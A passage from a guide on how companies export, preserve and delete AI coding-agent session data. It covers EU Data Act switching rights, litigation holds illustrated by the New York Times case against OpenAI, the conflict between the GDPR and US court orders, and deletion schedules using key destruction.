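The EU Data Act gives business customers a more useful right. Since 12 September 2025, it has required cloud providers to help customers switch to another provider or to their own equipment. Customers can ask for their "exportable data", which covers the service's input and output data, as well as metadata generated by the customer's use.

Session data stored by a hosted coding agent fits this description well:

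| Material on the provider's servers | Is it likely to be exportable? |
|---|---|
| Prompts, files the customer uploaded, and the resulting code | Yes |
| Model replies, tool calls, results and timestamps | Probably, as output and metadata |
| Hidden reasoning and encrypted compaction | Disputed, because the provider may claim a trade secret |
| System prompts and internal routing records | Probably not, if they reveal how the service works |
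| KV cache | Probably not, and another provider's model couldn't use it |

The first difficulty is whether the Act covers the service. Its definition refers to on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources, which fits an agent that runs and stores its sessions on the provider's machines. It is less clear whether the definition fits a harness on Ana's laptop that only sends requests to a model. The Act doesn't mention coding agents, and a court could treat the two arrangements differently.

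The second difficulty is that the Act excludes a provider's trade secrets from exportable data, and Bolin has described OpenAI's hidden reasoning as "proprietary". But the contract must list the categories of internal data that the provider withholds to protect its trade secrets, and these exemptions must not impede or delay the switch.

A customer could argue that withholding the reasoning makes it harder to switch providers in the middle of a long investigation. The provider could reply that another model can continue from the files and the readable messages. The handoff experiments support that reply for many programming tasks, though with some loss. Even if the customer won, it would need the reasoning in readable form.

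Under the Act's standard terms, the notice period for a switch can be no longer than two months. The provider then has up to 30 days to complete the switch, or longer if 30 days isn't technically feasible. After that, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data before the provider must erase it. Ana's employer should open the export and check that the subagents' files are there before this retrieval period ends. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for the switch itself.

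This section describes the GDPR and the Data Act as the EU adopted them. The European Commission proposed changes to both in November 2025, so a company with a dispute should check the current text.

### When a court overrides deletion

A lawsuit can require a company to keep data it would otherwise delete. In the United States, the duty begins when the company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even before a judge orders anything. The company then has to stop deleting relevant records, which is called a litigation hold.

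In The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. The order affected most ChatGPT accounts and developers who used OpenAI's models through its API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers or developers with zero data retention. Affected users couldn't opt out, and most had nothing to do with the dispute.

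OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. The company returned to its usual deletion periods but still had to keep some of the data it had already preserved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026. Conversations that a provider preserves can therefore end up with the opposing side's lawyers.

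On 9 July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds that the accusations include the deletion of ChatGPT conversation logs. These are one side's allegations. As of 2 November, both sides were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which can settle claims without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

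European customers can face a conflict between the GDPR and American court orders. The GDPR allows a company to keep data that it needs to defend a legal claim, but an American court order doesn't count as a legal obligation under the GDPR because only obligations under EU or member state law qualify. The company therefore needs another legal ground, and should preserve only what the case requires.

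Zero data retention reduces this risk because the provider has little to preserve, but it doesn't cover Ana's own transcripts. If a client threatened to sue over the wrong due dates, her employer would have to stop Claude Code's 30-day clean-up from deleting the migration session. Keeping every developer's transcripts forever in case of a lawsuit would be far more than a legal hold requires, and would give a future opponent more to request.

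### Separating permanent records from temporary ones

Privacy law may require a company to remove one person's data from an old record, which is difficult if the record is a transcript in Git. A team can avoid most of this difficulty by deciding, before the session ends, where to store each kind of material.

| Material | Where to keep it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Code, tests and the reason for the change | Git | Normally never |
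| The name of the session | Git, in the commit message | Never, since it reveals nothing by itself |
| Redacted transcript | Archive with restricted access | On a fixed date, unless a hold applies |
| Passwords and keys | Vault | When the team replaces them |
| Records under a litigation hold | A restricted copy, with the reason for the hold | When the hold ends and no other reason remains |

Even this arrangement leaves some personal data in Git, because each commit contains its author's name and usually an email address. The team should also keep customers' names out of commit messages and tests.

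The archive can work out a deletion date for each transcript:

deletion date = the latest of (end of need, end of legal minimum, end of litigation hold).

Suppose Ana archives a session on 30 November 2026 and needs it for one year. No law sets a minimum period, so the archive should delete it on 30 November 2027. If a client sues and the legal hold lasts until 15 March 2028, the deletion moves to that date. The "end of need" has to be a specific date with a reason, because if the team writes "may be useful someday", the formula gives no deletion date. If somebody has a valid right to earlier erasure, the team has to remove that person's data before the deletion date.

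Deleting an archived transcript doesn't remove older copies from backups. One method is to encrypt each transcript with its own key before copying it anywhere. On the deletion date, the team destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable. If the archive uses a hash chain, the team can compute the hashes from the encrypted files so that the chain remains valid after they destroy a key.

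Destroying the key works only if no readable copy exists elsewhere and the backups don't contain the key. It is also unsettled whether this always counts as erasure under the GDPR, so the team should delete the encrypted files as well when it can. To test the whole arrangement, Ana could put a fake password in a session, let the transcript expire, and then search for the password in the archive, the exports, the Git clones and a restored backup.
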